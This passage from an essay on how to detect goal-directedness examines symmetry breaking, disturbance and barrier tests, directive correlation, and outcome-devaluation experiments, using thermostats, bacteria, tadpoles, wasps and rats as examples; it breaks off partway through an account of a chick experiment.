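The words "after practice" are needed because an animal cannot know about a reversal before it has had any sign of it. Going the wrong way on the first few trials is therefore not evidence against a goal. The ball will not improve with any number of trials, but an animal may need several, so the experimenter should decide beforehand how much practice to allow.

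An animal could pass by forming a new habit. After enough meals on the right, it might turn right at the high tone as automatically as it used to turn left. The food would have shaped the habit, but the animal would be responding only to the tone when it chose. Experiments that switch or devalue the outcome after training can help distinguish such a habit from a choice that depends on what the animal expects to find.

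A fairly simple machine could also pass, such as one with a camera that recognises food and a motor that tilts the ridge towards it. Lights, tones and reversals would make no difference, because the machine would locate the food with its camera. The ball alone still fails, since it goes wherever the tilt takes it, so if anything here has a goal, it is the whole machine. Under this condition, the machine is in much the same position as the thermostat, which regulates something but may have no purpose of its own.

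### Desmond's deliberating organisms

Desmond also centres his account on symmetry breaking, but he uses it to replace goal-directedness as the mark of agency. By agency he means an organism's capacity to cause its own behaviour. He thinks goal-directedness can't explain this capacity, because natural selection can produce goal-directed behaviour without agency.

To show this, he writes behaviour as a function of everything the organism senses:

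*B* = *f*(Γ)

If natural selection has shaped *f* into a set of commands of the form "in this situation, do that", then selection has, in Desmond's metaphor, "pre-decided" what the organism will do, and the organism no more causes its own behaviour than a robot lawnmower does. One could answer that agency is goal-directedness in new or uncertain environments, for which selection couldn't have prepared the organism. Desmond accepts that this might work, but novelty or uncertainty would then be what distinguishes agents from other systems, and the concept would lose the simplicity that made it attractive.

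He is less convincing when he suggests that no set of commands may exist in such environments. He cites a proof that certain decision problems with incomplete information are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve all of them. But an animal doesn't have to solve such problems perfectly, and its actual behaviour, including its mistakes, might still follow a set of rules.

He proposes deliberation instead, and his model is a judge deciding on a sentence. A judge in a show trial aims at an outcome that the regime has already chosen. Another judge might apply a rule that takes 25 per cent off the sentence for three mitigating factors and 30 per cent for four. That judge is only calculating, and whoever wrote the rule made the real decision. A judge who deliberates weighs the details of the case against one another and reaches a decision that no ideology or rule had fixed.

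Desmond's biological example is a gazelle grazing as a lion approaches. At some distance the gazelle hesitates, because it has evolved tendencies to feed and to flee, and it can't do both. He calls this a symmetry between goals. The options are equal relative to what natural selection has equipped the gazelle to do, and the gazelle breaks the symmetry by running or continuing to eat. It doesn't need to picture the future. It "weighs" the options only in the sense that the lion and the grass activate competing mechanisms to different degrees.

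This differs from the proposal about possible outcomes because the gazelle has two competing goals, while the maze involves choosing which option serves a single goal. Desmond says that goal-directedness is neither sufficient nor necessary for deliberation, so his model is not an early version of the proposal, though both could be true of the same animal.

Desmond considers the objection that a rock balanced on a precipice also breaks a symmetry when the wind tips it to one side. He replies that Newton's laws already determine what the rock will do. That can't be the whole answer, because the gazelle's body obeys the laws of physics too, and Desmond says his view is compatible with determinism. He judges the rock against physics but the gazelle against natural selection. A simpler reply would be that the rock has no evolved tendencies to bring into balance.

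A harder case is an automaton that only appears to deliberate. The gazelle might move a short distance away and watch whether the lion follows. This looks like deliberation, but natural selection could have produced a routine for exactly this kind of doubt. Desmond replies that we can tell deliberation from such a routine only case by case. On his view, agency explains particular acts and doesn't sort organisms into agents and non-agents. This is reasonable, but it leaves his model without a general test.

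### Bacteria with competing signals

Desmond applies his model to *E. coli*, which has several kinds of receptor for chemicals in the water. The table gives part of his summary.

| Signal | Receptor | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Aspartate (an amino acid) | Tar | Approach |
| Metal ions | Tar | Avoid |
| Serine (an amino acid) | Tsr | Approach |
| Leucine (an amino acid) | Tsr | Avoid |
| Ribose and galactose (sugars) | Trg | Approach |
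| Oxygen | Aer and Tsr | Approach or avoid |

Desmond reports that the bacteria show "pausing behavior" when the signals conflict, which he takes to indicate a symmetry between goals. It is unclear whether selection has also settled how the pause ends. The receptors form clusters in which the state of one affects the output of the rest. If the exact layout of a cluster is peculiar to an individual cell, Desmond thinks this would favour treating the resulting behaviour as the cell's own. He suggests using devices that control a bacterium's surroundings at the micrometre scale to find out what triggers individual decisions. He would call a cell's movements agential if only its particular circumstances could explain them.

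The pause itself is weak evidence of a goal, because any system with two nearly balanced influences tends to linger, including the rock on the precipice. In the equation for the ridge, a ball that starts at 0 takes longer to leave the middle when *h* is small. With *r* = 1 and no noise, it reaches *x* = 1 in about 3.4 units of time if *h* is 0.1, but takes about 10.4 if *h* is 0.001.

Unexplained variation is no better as evidence. Peahens reject peacocks with too few eyespots on their trains, but above that minimum nobody has found a single feature that predicts which males they accept. Desmond thinks this may be a sign of deliberation, but researchers may equally have not yet found the right feature or combination of features. If we treated unexplained choices as evidence of agency, we would have to attribute less agency to peahens whenever researchers got better at predicting their choices.

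His bacterial example is more useful for the condition about separating cue and outcome. *E. coli* can, to some extent, reach the same outcome through different cues, because different receptors can lead it to food. But its receptors determine which cues it can use, so a single bacterium probably couldn't learn that an unfamiliar chemical now meant sugar. It also fails when an old cue has a new outcome, since it will swim towards a useless chemical that triggers the right receptor. According to Desmond, how strongly a compound attracts bacteria is generally only loosely related to how much it helps them grow.

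On a strict reading of the condition, the bacterium's behaviour follows the cue and not the food. Over many generations, selection can connect new cues to food, so the lineage could be said to meet the condition even if the cell doesn't. But the goal would then belong to the lineage, which few people mean when they say that a bacterium is looking for sugar. It seems better to accept that bacteria meet the condition only within a narrow range of cues.

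### Choices that a goal leaves to chance

A choice between equal options can serve a goal even if the goal doesn't determine which option is chosen. If a hungry dog stands halfway between two identical bowls of food, a slight movement of its head may decide which one it goes to. The dog breaks the symmetry in pursuit of food, but that goal doesn't favour either bowl.

The proposal can accommodate this if we specify which options the outcome selects between. The prospect of food explains why the dog went to a bowl and not to the door. Suppose a maze has four arms, and the experimenter puts food in two of them, chosen at random. The animal always enters an arm with food, but picks between the two by chance. Recording its choice takes 2 bits, because all four arms are equally likely, but only 1 bit if we already know which two arms have food. The food's location therefore accounts for one bit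 and chance for the other.

Similarly, if an organism chose without any decisive input from its senses, Desmond would call the result noise or random choice, not deliberation.

Sometimes, though, randomness serves a goal. An animal that zigzags away from a predator does better if its next turn is unpredictable. In *Neurocognitive free will*, Hills (2019) includes the ability to adjust unpredictability to serve goals among the capacities he thinks free will requires. The goal then determines how random the behaviour is, while each turn is left to chance. To detect the goal, an experimenter would have to compare how predictable the animal's turns were with and without a predator, because the direction of individual turns would not reveal it.

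### Goals without equal options

Samengo gives the example of a football that starts anywhere in the stadium and ends up in the goal. A striker in front of an open net has only one sensible option, but she is still trying to score. Many ordinary goals are like this, so a definition that required equal options would be too narrow.

An experimenter can often create equal options where there were none. In training, for example, she could put the net on the left or the right at random and see whether the striker's shots followed it. One direction would still be better on any given shot, but before each placement both would be equally likely to be the right one.

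Nor do the options have to be equally attractive. In the equation, we can divide the bias into two parts:

*h* = *h*₀ + *as*

Here *h*₀ is a fixed preference for one side, *s* is 1 when the food is on the right and −1 when it is on the left, and *a* measures how strongly the food's location affects the choice. Only *a* matters for the goal. Suppose an animal prefers the left arm, and enters it on 95 per cent of trials when the food is there and on 35 per cent when it isn't. Its choices share about 0.32 bits of information with the food's location, although the two arms were never equal options for it.

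This reply preserves the method but weakens the definition. If the options needn't be equal, symmetry breaking no longer makes something a goal. Starting with equal options is still a convenient way to detect one, because any consistent preference must then come from something the experimenter has varied. The remaining claim is that choices depend on where an outcome can be obtained, and still do when the cues change.

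### What history leaves for the outcome to explain

The most serious objection is that explaining the choice never requires the possible future outcome, because past outcomes explain the bias, which explains the choice.

This is largely right for simple cases. In *The Physics of Causation*, Cronin and Walker (2026) define selection as reducing a set of options to only those that persist over time, and they think it also happens outside biology. Selection in this sense acts on what has actually happened. It has given the bacterium a bias towards certain chemicals, and the bias will remain even if those chemicals never lead to food again. Saying that a possible outcome selected the cell's direction is at best shorthand for this history.

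But explaining where a goal came from doesn't remove it. *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels* (2014) formally models an individual's goal at each moment as a function of both its own history and its environment's. Different histories can give two individuals different goals, and an individual that reaches its goal stays there. In this model, an individual still has a goal even though history determines what that goal is. The identical-state argument also limits what history can explain, because once the bias exists, the system would behave the same way even if the bias had arisen by accident.

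The future outcome explains more when a system can work out the consequences of something it has never done. Suppose a woman always turns left at a junction to buy milk. One morning she reads a notice that the shop has moved to a street on the right, and she turns right. Every rewarded turn had been to the left, so a bias built up from those turns would have sent her left again. Her history explains how she learned to read and why she trusts notices, but to explain why she turned right, we also have to mention where she now believes the milk will be.

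## Disturbing the system: persistence, plasticity and their counterexamples

Suppose roadworks close the street to the shop's new address. If the woman is going there for milk, she will probably take another street, and if a neighbour stops her to talk, she will set off again afterwards. In the oldest behavioural test for a goal, an observer pushes a system off course like this and records whether it returns, and by how many routes.

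*The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) gives the usual definitions. A system is persistent with respect to an outcome if it compensates for disturbances within a certain range and so stays on course for that outcome. It is plastic if it reaches the outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths. A disturbance is something that would have prevented the outcome if the system hadn't compensated, so a breeze against a parked lorry doesn't count. The definitions aren't limited to movement. Russell (1945), in *Goal-Directed Activity in Life*, thought that organisms' development and functioning were as end-directed as their behaviour.

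Neither definition mentions goals, so an observer can apply both without first deciding whether a system has a goal. But the ball in the bowl meets both, because it rolls back after a push and reaches the bottom from any side. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls the task of excluding such cases the equilibrium problem.

### Energy, error and matched responses

Rosenblueth and colleagues had a partial solution in 1943. Their work grew out of a wartime project that Pickering describes in *The Birth of Cybernetics*. Wiener and Bigelow were trying to build a device that predicted where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of negative feedback.

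Rosenblueth and colleagues call behaviour active if the object itself supplies the energy for it, perhaps from a store. Active behaviour is purposeful if one can interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation in space or time to something else. Purposeful behaviour involves feedback if the remaining error controls it along the way. The ball isn't active, because its energy comes from whoever pushed it. A thermostat with its heater is active, because cold air doesn't power the heater. A clock runs on its own stored energy, but they deny that it is purposeful, because it isn't heading for any particular final condition.

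The energy requirement is easy to get around. If we put a battery-powered electromagnet under a pendulum with a steel bob and count the battery as part of the system, the system supplies some of the energy for its own return. Requiring control by error doesn't help much either, because the bob's distance from its resting point also determines how hard gravity pulls it back.

Gerd Sommerhoff proposed a more exact condition in 1950, called directive correlation. Wallenmaier (1973), in *An Explication of the Physiological Concept of Function*, quotes his definition, which involves four things. A starting condition *C* affects both the circumstances *E* and the system's response *R*, and these together lead to a later outcome *G*. The response is directively correlated with the circumstances if

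1. within some range, any change in *C* would change both *E* and *R*, and
2. every pair of *E* and *R* produced in this way would lead to *G*, while mismatched pairs would not.

In the heated room, let *C* be the outside temperature, *E* the rate at which the room loses heat at 20 °C, and *R* the average heating. With the windows shut, the room loses 3 °C an hour when it is 5 °C outside and 5 °C an hour when it is −5 °C outside, and the thermostat provides enough heating to match the loss in each case. If it provided only 3 °C an hour when the room was losing 5, the temperature would start to fall by 2 °C an hour. The heating matches the loss down to −10 °C outside, where the heater reaches its limit of 6 °C an hour. A heater jammed at half power fails the first condition because the weather doesn't affect its output.

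The definition concerns what would happen if *C* varied, so a thermostat still qualifies during a week of constant weather. Wallenmaier objects that the definition doesn't allow for degrees. A system that can handle two values of a disturbance counts the same as one that can handle 25, and a system that usually compensates but sometimes fails doesn't fit. Many of the body's signals, for example, are hormones that travel through the bloodstream and reach their targets only with high probability. Ernest Nagel, who developed Sommerhoff's approach in 1961, suggested measuring how wide a range of disturbances a system could handle.

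A pendulum can also satisfy directive correlation. The bob of a one-metre pendulum takes about half a second to reach its lowest point whether it is released 1 cm or 2 cm to the side, because gravity pulls it back twice as hard from 2 cm. If the pull were half as strong throughout the swing, the bob would take about 0.7 seconds. So the bob's position and the force on it both depend on the release point, and the bob reaches its lowest point on time only if the force matches the position.

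### Nagel's independence condition

Nagel, again following Sommerhoff, tried to exclude the pendulum by requiring independent variables. Two variables are independent if, within certain limits, any value of one is compatible with any value of the other at the same moment. The position of the pendulum's bob fixes the force on it. If *m* is the bob's mass, *g* the acceleration due to gravity, *L* the length of the string and *x* a small distance to the side, the force is approximately

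*F* = −*mgx*/*L*

If a pendulum has a one-metre string and its bob is 2 cm to the side, the laws of physics require the force pulling the bob back to be 2 per cent of its weight, but they allow the heater in a room at 17 °C to be on or off.

But a *working* thermostat always turns the heater on at 17 °C, so the disturbance and the response aren't independent either. Andrew Woodfield made this criticism, and Nagel responded by requiring independence apart from any balance the system itself brings about. His example was the governor of a steam engine, whose arms spread as the engine speeds up, reducing the supply of steam. With the governor disconnected, any spread of the arms is compatible with any engine speed.

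Bedau replies that one can do the same to the ball and bowl. If someone shatters the bowl, the ball's position no longer determines a force back towards the bottom. The cases aren't quite alike, because the disconnected governor's arms can still take any position, whereas the broken bowl exerts no restoring force at all. But before breaking the bowl, one could have reshaped it to give almost any force at any position. A thermostat still differs from the bowl in having a switch that changes while the system is running. That difference seems real, though one has to look inside the system to find it.

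| Condition | Ball in a bowl | Damped pendulum | Thermostat and heater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns after a push and from various starting points | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supplies the energy for its return | No | No | Yes |
| Directive correlation, without independence | Yes, for small pushes | Yes, for small pushes | Yes |
| Disturbance and response always independent | No | No | No |
| Independent apart from the balance the system brings about | Disputed | Disputed | Yes |

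Nagel didn't make clear which variables had to be independent, so Bedau also considers other versions of the condition. One of his examples is a simplified account of how a mammal's blood stays at about 90 per cent water, in which the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it.

| Possible requirement | Bedau's objection |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | A pendulum on a rubber band passes, because the temperature changes the band's length |
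| At least two independent forces restore the system | A steel bob above a magnet passes, because both gravity and magnetism pull it back |
| The restoring forces are also coordinated | The control of water in the blood fails, because the kidneys and muscles each respond only to the blood |
| The link between disturbance and response is not simple and direct | A pendulum passes if someone adds enough machinery |

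To illustrate the last objection, he imagines hanging one pendulum from another, powering its magnet from a distant waterfall and making the length of its rubber band depend on the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge. The resulting system is extremely complicated but still has no goal.

### Whether a goal has to be good for something

Bedau concludes that these conditions leave out value. He imagines a creature whose organ of balance works like a marble in a bowl, and people who use a marble in a bowl to check whether a surface is stable. The marble moves as it did before, but it now has a function and contributes to somebody's goal. He thinks the difference is that its behaviour now benefits something.

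Bedau uses "benefits" to mean that the behaviour serves the interests of something with a good of its own. Water is good for a plant, which can be better or worse off even if it doesn't want anything. Water also keeps a whirlpool going in a draining bath, but Bedau denies that this is good for the whirlpool. He treats value as necessary but not sufficient for a goal, and accepts that somebody's mistaken belief that the behaviour was valuable may meet this requirement.

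A defender of the disturbance test can explain the marble without mentioning value. The creature as a whole passes the test because it recovers its balance after a shove, and the marble is one of the parts that make this recovery possible. Bedau anticipates something like this, pointing out that a solar system could contain a marble in a bowl without either of them having a goal, so belonging to a complicated system isn't enough. But the defender is relying on the larger system's ability to compensate for disturbances, not on its complexity. The equilibrium problem then applies to the creature, and the defender still has to say how its recovery from a shove differs from a pendulum's return to rest.

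Harmful goals provide a better argument against Bedau. Tugby cites Rosenblueth and Wiener's point that someone might build a weapon which, contrary to their intentions, is organised to kill innocent victims. It could pursue them around every obstacle although nobody wanted them dead or thought that killing them would do any good. If the weapon has that goal, value isn't necessary for goal-directedness.

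Value also makes no difference to the results of the test. A marble that someone is using rolls back just as an unused one does. Bedau can say that this is why disturbing a system can never show that it has a goal. His opponents can reply that whom a goal benefits is a separate question. The second answer is more useful to someone who only wants to know whether a system regulates something.

### Fields that direct what is inside them

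Another way to deal with the equilibrium problem is to accept that the ball has a goal. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, come close to this with their field theory. A field is a large physical structure that influences smaller things anywhere inside it, as the sugar gradient influences the bacterium. They contrast this "upper direction" with lateral direction, in which things of similar size affect each other. A grain of sand that knocks a bacterium off course directs it laterally. Because the gradient extends over a wide area, it can still guide the bacterium from wherever the collision leaves it.

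In field theory, persistence and plasticity are therefore signs of goal-directedness but don't define it. A goal-directed thing must also have some freedom to depart from the direction the field gives it. According to the theory, a ball in a funnel is teleological to some degree, because gravity directs it and bumps in the surface can deflect it. If the ball is instead in a tube barely wider than itself, it is no longer teleological, because it can hardly deviate.

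Their examples of things directed by fields also include sunflowers turning towards the sun and self-driving cars following satellite navigation. The examples differ in how much of their behaviour comes from inside. A crumpled piece of paper in the wind has very little autonomy, whereas an animal's hormones form a field inside it that directs its organs.

The theory usefully predicts that persistence should end at the edge of the field. If a current carries a bacterium beyond the gradient, the bacterium has nothing to guide it back. But the woman going to buy milk can't see or smell the shop for most of the way. Babcock and McShea suggest that wants might act as fields within the brain, and admit that this is speculative. If they can always propose an inner field when there is no outer one, it is hard to see what would count against the theory. Counting the ball as goal-directed also raises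 the problem that Nagel feared. If nearly every process that settles down has a goal, saying that something has one tells us little.

### Bacteria that return to their usual tumbling

Uri Alon and colleagues disturbed the bacterium's internal machinery in *Robustness in bacterial chemotaxis* (1999). *E. coli* swims in straight runs, separated by tumbles that point it in a new direction. If someone suddenly adds an attractant such as aspartate throughout the water, the cells tumble less at first but return to their previous rate within minutes. This return, called adaptation, lets them detect further increases.

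They altered the amounts of several proteins involved, varying the enzyme CheR, for example, from about half to about 50 times its normal level. The cells' usual tumbling rate and the time they took to adapt changed considerably. But throughout that range, the cells returned almost exactly to the tumbling rate they had before the aspartate arrived.

A model that Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler had published two years earlier explains this result. Let *a* be the activity of the receptors, which makes the cell tumble, and let *m* be the number of chemical tags on them, which increases their activity. CheR adds tags at a constant rate *R*, and another enzyme removes them only from active receptors, at a rate *Ba*. Then

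d*m*/d*t* = *R* − *Ba*

The number of tags stops changing when *a* = *R*/*B*, whatever the amount of aspartate. Suppose *R* is 1 and *B* is 2, so the usual activity is 0.5. If aspartate reduces the activity to 0.1, tags accumulate, at first at a rate of 0.8, until the activity returns to 0.5. If *R* is 1.5 instead, the activity returns to 0.75.

The cells persisted in returning to a particular rate of tumbling, not in approaching food, since the aspartate was equally concentrated everywhere and they had nowhere better to go. The rate they returned to also depended on how much CheR they had, so changing the amount of CheR was like turning the dial on a thermostat. The experiment therefore shows that part of the bacterium's steering is very robust, but evidence that food is its goal has to come from other tests.

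### Tadpole faces

Laura Vandenberg, Dany Adams and Michael Levin studied persistence in development in 2012 by inducing facial defects in embryos of the frog *Xenopus*. As the tadpoles grew, they measured the shapes and positions of facial structures from landmarks in photographs. Over the first few months, abnormal jaws and branchial arches, which support the gills, became much closer to normal. Misplaced structures also moved differently from the same structures in normal tadpoles.

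This last finding matters because growth could make a defect look smaller without correcting it. A jaw 0.2 mm out of place is off by 20 per cent of the width of a 1 mm face, but by only 4 per cent once the face has grown to 5 mm. If growth alone explained the change, the misplaced structures would have moved just as normal ones do, and they didn't.

Levin describes results like these in terms of goals. He calls the normal anatomy a target and says that tissues work towards it by reducing the difference between it and their present shape. He often cites William James's idea that intelligence involves reaching the same end by different means. He also thinks that whether to treat a tissue as having goals is an empirical question, and that the answer depends on how well doing so helps people predict and control the tissue.

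Unusual paths are weaker evidence of goal-directedness than they may seem, because any system with an attractor takes unusual paths from unusual starting points. A ball released at different points in a bowl takes different paths to the bottom. The tadpoles rule out simple growth, but not a developmental process that settles into a normal face as the ball settles at the bottom of the bowl.

When Levin and his colleagues briefly blocked electrical communication between the cells of cut flatworms, some pieces regenerated with two heads. When they cut these worms again in plain water, well after the treatment had ended, the pieces again grew two heads. Levin takes this to mean that the worm stores a target which experimenters can rewrite, as they could reset a thermostat. This is better evidence for a stored target than recovery alone, but a ball pushed over a ridge into another valley also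 stays there and returns after small pushes, without storing a target. Finding the part of the worm that stores the target, and changing it without otherwise altering how the worm grows, would support Levin's reading.

### The digger wasp

The best-known disturbance experiment on an insect seems to show inflexibility. A female digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* brings paralysed prey to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes in to inspect the burrow, then comes out and drags the prey in. In 1879 the naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre reported moving a cricket a short distance away during the inspection. The wasp brought it back to the entrance and went in to inspect again. He did this 40 times with one wasp, and she never took the cricket straight in.

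Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett made the story of the Sphex wasp famous as an example of behaviour that looks intelligent but is purely mechanical. Fred Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced it through the original studies and found that endless repetition was not the standard result. Fabre himself had tested another group of wasps, which dragged the cricket straight in after a few repetitions. Later studies also gave mixed results, and much other research shows that digger wasps adapt their behaviour to circumstances.

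Even the wasp that repeated her routine 40 times persisted in one respect, because each time she found the cricket and brought it back. The only thing she failed to adjust was the order of the later steps. Whether she passed depends on whether the goal is "cricket at the entrance" or "cricket in the burrow", and the experimenter should have decided that beforehand. Fabre's two groups also show the risk of judging a whole species by one dramatic case.

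### Barriers and passive comparisons

An important strength of the wasp experiment is that it uses an unusual disturbance. Crickets rarely move a few inches while a wasp is inside its burrow, so natural selection is unlikely to have produced a specific response. A system that copes only with disturbances it was built for, or that its ancestors regularly met, might just have a separate reaction for each. Experimenters should therefore include disturbances that are new to the system.

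A new disturbance can also show what the system is regulating. Suppose a lamp beside the thermostat keeps its sensor 4 °C warmer than the rest of the room. The thermostat will hold the sensor at 20 °C and let the room settle at about 16 °C. The earlier tests with the windows were all compatible with the goal of a warm room, but this one shows that the thermostat regulates only the temperature of its sensor.

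The most informative disturbance is often a barrier that requires the system to move away from the outcome first. William James pointed out in 1890 that iron filings stick to a card placed between them and a magnet, whereas Romeo would climb the wall or find some other way to reach Juliet. If a system always rolls downhill on a surface of height *V*, with its speed proportional to the slope, then

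d*x*/d*t* = −d*V*/d*x*, and so d*V*/d*t* = −(d*V*/d*x*)²

The second expression is never positive, so the system never climbs. A real ball has momentum and can climb a little, but a ball released 5 cm above the bottom can't get over a 6 cm ridge.

Random shaking could eventually carry it over, so the experimenter should vary the length of the detour. Suppose a steady force pulls the system towards the outcome, and it has to back away by a distance *L* to get round the barrier. If *f* is the strength of the pull and *D* the strength of the shaking, the average wait is roughly proportional to

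e^(*fL*/*D*)

If *fL*/*D* is 5, doubling the detour makes the shaken ball take about e⁵, or 148, times as long, while an animal that walks round at a steady speed takes only about twice as long.

The barrier must also let the cue through. A dog needs to see or smell the food behind a fence. For a bacterium, the barrier should be a membrane that sugar can cross but cells can't. If the sugar has to go round too, it will form a gradient along the open route, and the cell can reach the source by following rising concentrations. With the membrane, the cell's random tumbles might still get it round a short barrier, but it would probably have much more trouble with a long one.

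Finally, the experimenter should apply the same disturbances to a passive system with the same attractor. For the thermostat, this could be the room with the jammed heater, which also settles at 20 °C in ordinary weather. Insulation is another good comparison. Wallenmaier distinguishes blocking a disturbance, as a thermos flask does, from actively compensating for it. Suppose a very well-insulated room, with *k* at 0.02 per hour, starts at 20 °C with no heating when it is 5 °C outside. After two hours it will still be at about 19.4 °C, so an experimenter who ran only a short test could easily mistake it for a room with a thermostat. After two days it will have cooled to about 10.7 °C.

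Passing the barrier test doesn't prove that a system is goal-directed either. When a dam blocks a stream, the water rises until it flows round the dam, because more keeps arriving from behind. The test should therefore compare the system with the most capable passive one possible, which may be a stream rather than a marble.

### How the test misleads

Some systems with goals fail the test. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a snake that strikes at a frog too quickly to correct its movement on the way. If the frog moves after the strike has begun, the snake misses, even though it was trying to catch the frog. The patient with cerebellar disease would fail as well, because he can't steady the glass. So the experimenter has to choose disturbances that the system has time to detect and is able to correct.

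The disturbance can also remove the goal. Tugby imagines a cat waiting at a mousehole. Just as the mouse appears, the owner offers the cat some salmon, and the cat forgets the mouse. A person who gives up easily can still have a goal. In another of Tugby's examples, taken from Lowell Nissen, someone wants to unlock a door but would give up if the lock looked intimidating.

Wolfgang Köhler found that the distance to the food could affect the result of a barrier test. When he threw food well beyond a fence, a dog immediately turned and ran round to it. When he dropped the food just on the other side, the same dog stayed with her nose against the fence. She plainly wanted the food both times and knew how to make a detour, so a single trial with the food close by would have been misleading.

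Saying that a system has a goal if it would reach the outcome when nothing interfered doesn't settle these cases unless we limit what counts as interference. If "interfere" covers everything that could prevent the outcome, the condition is true of any system. Tugby notes that nobody can list all the possible obstacles in advance, but an experimenter can at least list the particular disturbances that she expects the system to overcome.

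The test can also suggest a goal that the system doesn't have. Tugby discusses a bird of prey that tries to kill its victims but regularly misses slightly and wounds them. Because it chases them persistently and from any direction, the test could suggest that its goal is to wound. The cat at the mousehole raises a similar problem. It would also go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, but that doesn't mean it was waiting there for cream.

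## Changing the outcome: tests from animal learning

Psychologists who study animal learning test whether behaviour is goal-directed by changing its outcome. They either make the outcome less valuable or arrange for it to come whether or not the animal acts. If the cat at the mousehole is waiting for a mouse, for example, it should lose interest once mice have started to make it sick. Putting obstacles in the cat's way wouldn't show whether it was waiting for a mouse, because a cat that went there out of habit might also walk round them.

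In their sense, an action is goal-directed if it depends on two things:

1. the animal's knowledge that the action produces the outcome, and
2. the outcome's current value to the animal.

A habit depends on neither. A cue such as the sight of a lever triggers it, because responding to that cue brought rewards in the past. As long as nothing changes, habits and goal-directed actions look the same. One hungry rat may press a lever to get food and another out of habit, but both get the food.

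Perez (2019) notes in *A Theory of Actions and Habits* that theories of learning commonly assume that more than one system controls such behaviour. One system takes an action's consequences into account. It might store the fact that pressing produces pellets and then evaluate how good pellets are now. A habit system might store only a score for pressing, which rises when a press is rewarded and falls when it isn't, with no record of what the reward was.

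### Making the food unpleasant

The classic experiment is by Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. They used hungry rats and two kinds of food.

1. The rats learned to press a lever for one food. They also received the other food, which came whether or not they pressed.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenters gave each rat an aversion to one of the foods by pairing it with illness. For the experimental group, this was the food they had worked for. For the control group, it was the free food.
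3. The rats went back to the lever, which no longer produced anything, and the experimenters recorded how much they pressed.

Rats pressed the lever less than the control group did when they had an aversion to the food it had produced. They had never received a pellet they disliked after pressing, so they seem to have combined two things they had learned separately, that pressing produced this food and that this food was now unpleasant.

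The control group is important because illness might make any rat less active or less interested in food. Both groups had been ill, so this can't explain the difference between them. The experimenters later let the rats earn food again and confirmed that the control group's aversion was about as strong as the experimental group's.

It also matters that the lever produced no food during the test. Suppose a rat has only a score *q* for pressing, and that after each press the score moves a tenth of the way towards the value *r* of whatever the rat gets:

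new *q* = *q* + 0.1(*r* − *q*)

Let *r* be 1 for a good pellet, 0 for nothing and −1 for a pellet the rat dislikes, and suppose *q* has reached 1 by the end of training. If the test delivered unpleasant pellets, *q* would fall below 0 after seven presses. The rat would then stop pressing and look goal-directed, although it was only unlearning a habit. If the test delivers nothing, *q* falls to 0.48 after seven presses in both groups, so this unlearning can't explain a difference between them.

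However, the lever itself might have become unpleasant by association, because the rats had usually seen it just before eating the food they worked for. An experimenter can control for this by using a single lever that produces one food when pushed left and another when pushed right. The lever is then equally associated with both foods. If making one food unpleasant reduces only the push that produced it, the rat must know which push leads to which food.

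### When an action becomes a habit

In 1982 Christopher Adams reported that rats trained with 100 rewarded presses pressed less for a food they had come to dislike, while those trained with 500 pressed about as much as rats that still liked it. The extra training seemed to have turned the action into a habit.

Dickinson argued in 1985 that the amount of training was not itself the cause. A rat that has trained for a long time presses at a steady rate, so it no longer finds out what happens when it presses more or less. Without that experience, it may lose track of the connection between pressing and food.

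If this is right, some ways of rewarding a rat should produce habits even without much training. Suppose one press in ten earns a pellet. A rat that speeds up from 10 presses a minute to 40 then gets 4 pellets a minute instead of 1. Now suppose a pellet becomes available at random, after a minute on average, and waits for the next press. If the presses are also randomly timed, the same increase in pressing raises the rat's earnings only from about 0.91 pellets a minute to 0.98. Dickinson reports that even limited training with such a weak connection between pressing and reward makes habits more likely. He concluded that the same activity can be an action or a habit depending on how the animal learned it, so an observer can't tell which it is from the movement alone.

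### Giving the reward for free

Making food unpleasant tests whether the animal cares about the outcome's current value. To test whether it is sensitive to the connection between action and outcome, experimenters can leave the value alone and remove the advantage of acting. Psychologists call this contingency degradation. One measure of contingency is

Δ*P* = *P*(reward | action) − *P*(reward | no action)

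Hammond (1980), in *The effect of contingency upon the appetitive conditioning of free-operant behavior*, used 57 rats that pressed a lever for water. Each second, the apparatus delivered water with one probability if the rat had pressed and another if it hadn't. Because Hammond set the two probabilities directly, the contingency stayed the same however fast the rat pressed.

Suppose the chance of water is 0.1 in a second with a press and 0 in a second without one. A rat that presses in 20 seconds of every minute gets about 2 drops a minute. If the experimenter raises the chance of water without a press to 0.1, the rat gets about 6 drops a minute whatever it does, and Δ*P* falls from 0.1 to 0. Each press is still as likely to be followed by water, so a rat sensitive only to that probability would keep pressing at the same rate. Hammond's rats pressed less when pressing no longer gave them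 an advantage.

The rats might have pressed less because they were less thirsty or were busy drinking. An experimenter can check this by training rats to earn a different reward with each of two actions, then giving only one of the rewards for free. Thirst, hunger and time spent at the dispenser would affect both actions, whereas a loss of contingency affects only the action that earned the now-free reward.

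*Dynamic Interactions between Induction and Reinforcement in the Organization of Behavior* separates the effect of how often food comes from the effect of making food depend on the behaviour. Rats given small amounts of food at intervals often drink a great deal in between. Control rats licked more as food came more often. Rats whose food depended on licking showed a further increase, which the paper attributes to that dependence.

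Sensitivity to contingency is weaker evidence of knowledge than sensitivity to value in a test without food. While the free water is arriving, a rat could gradually build up a score for waiting as well as one for pressing. Once the two scores were equal, the rat would have no reason to press, even though neither score contained any information about water.

### Chicks that chased their food away

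An experimenter can go further and make an action prevent its outcome. Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, did this with 40 hungry chicks. Starting when they were four days old, he trained them to eat from a cup in a narrow runway. During the tests, photocells tracked each chick and a motor moved the cup in the same direction. The cup moved twice as far as the chick for half the chicks, and half as far for the others.

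Let *d* be the distance to the cup at the start and *x* the distance the chick has walked towards it. The remaining gap is

*d* + 2*x* − *x* = *d* + *x* if the cup moves twice as far, and

*d* + *x*/2 − *x* = *d* − *x*/2 if it moves half as far.

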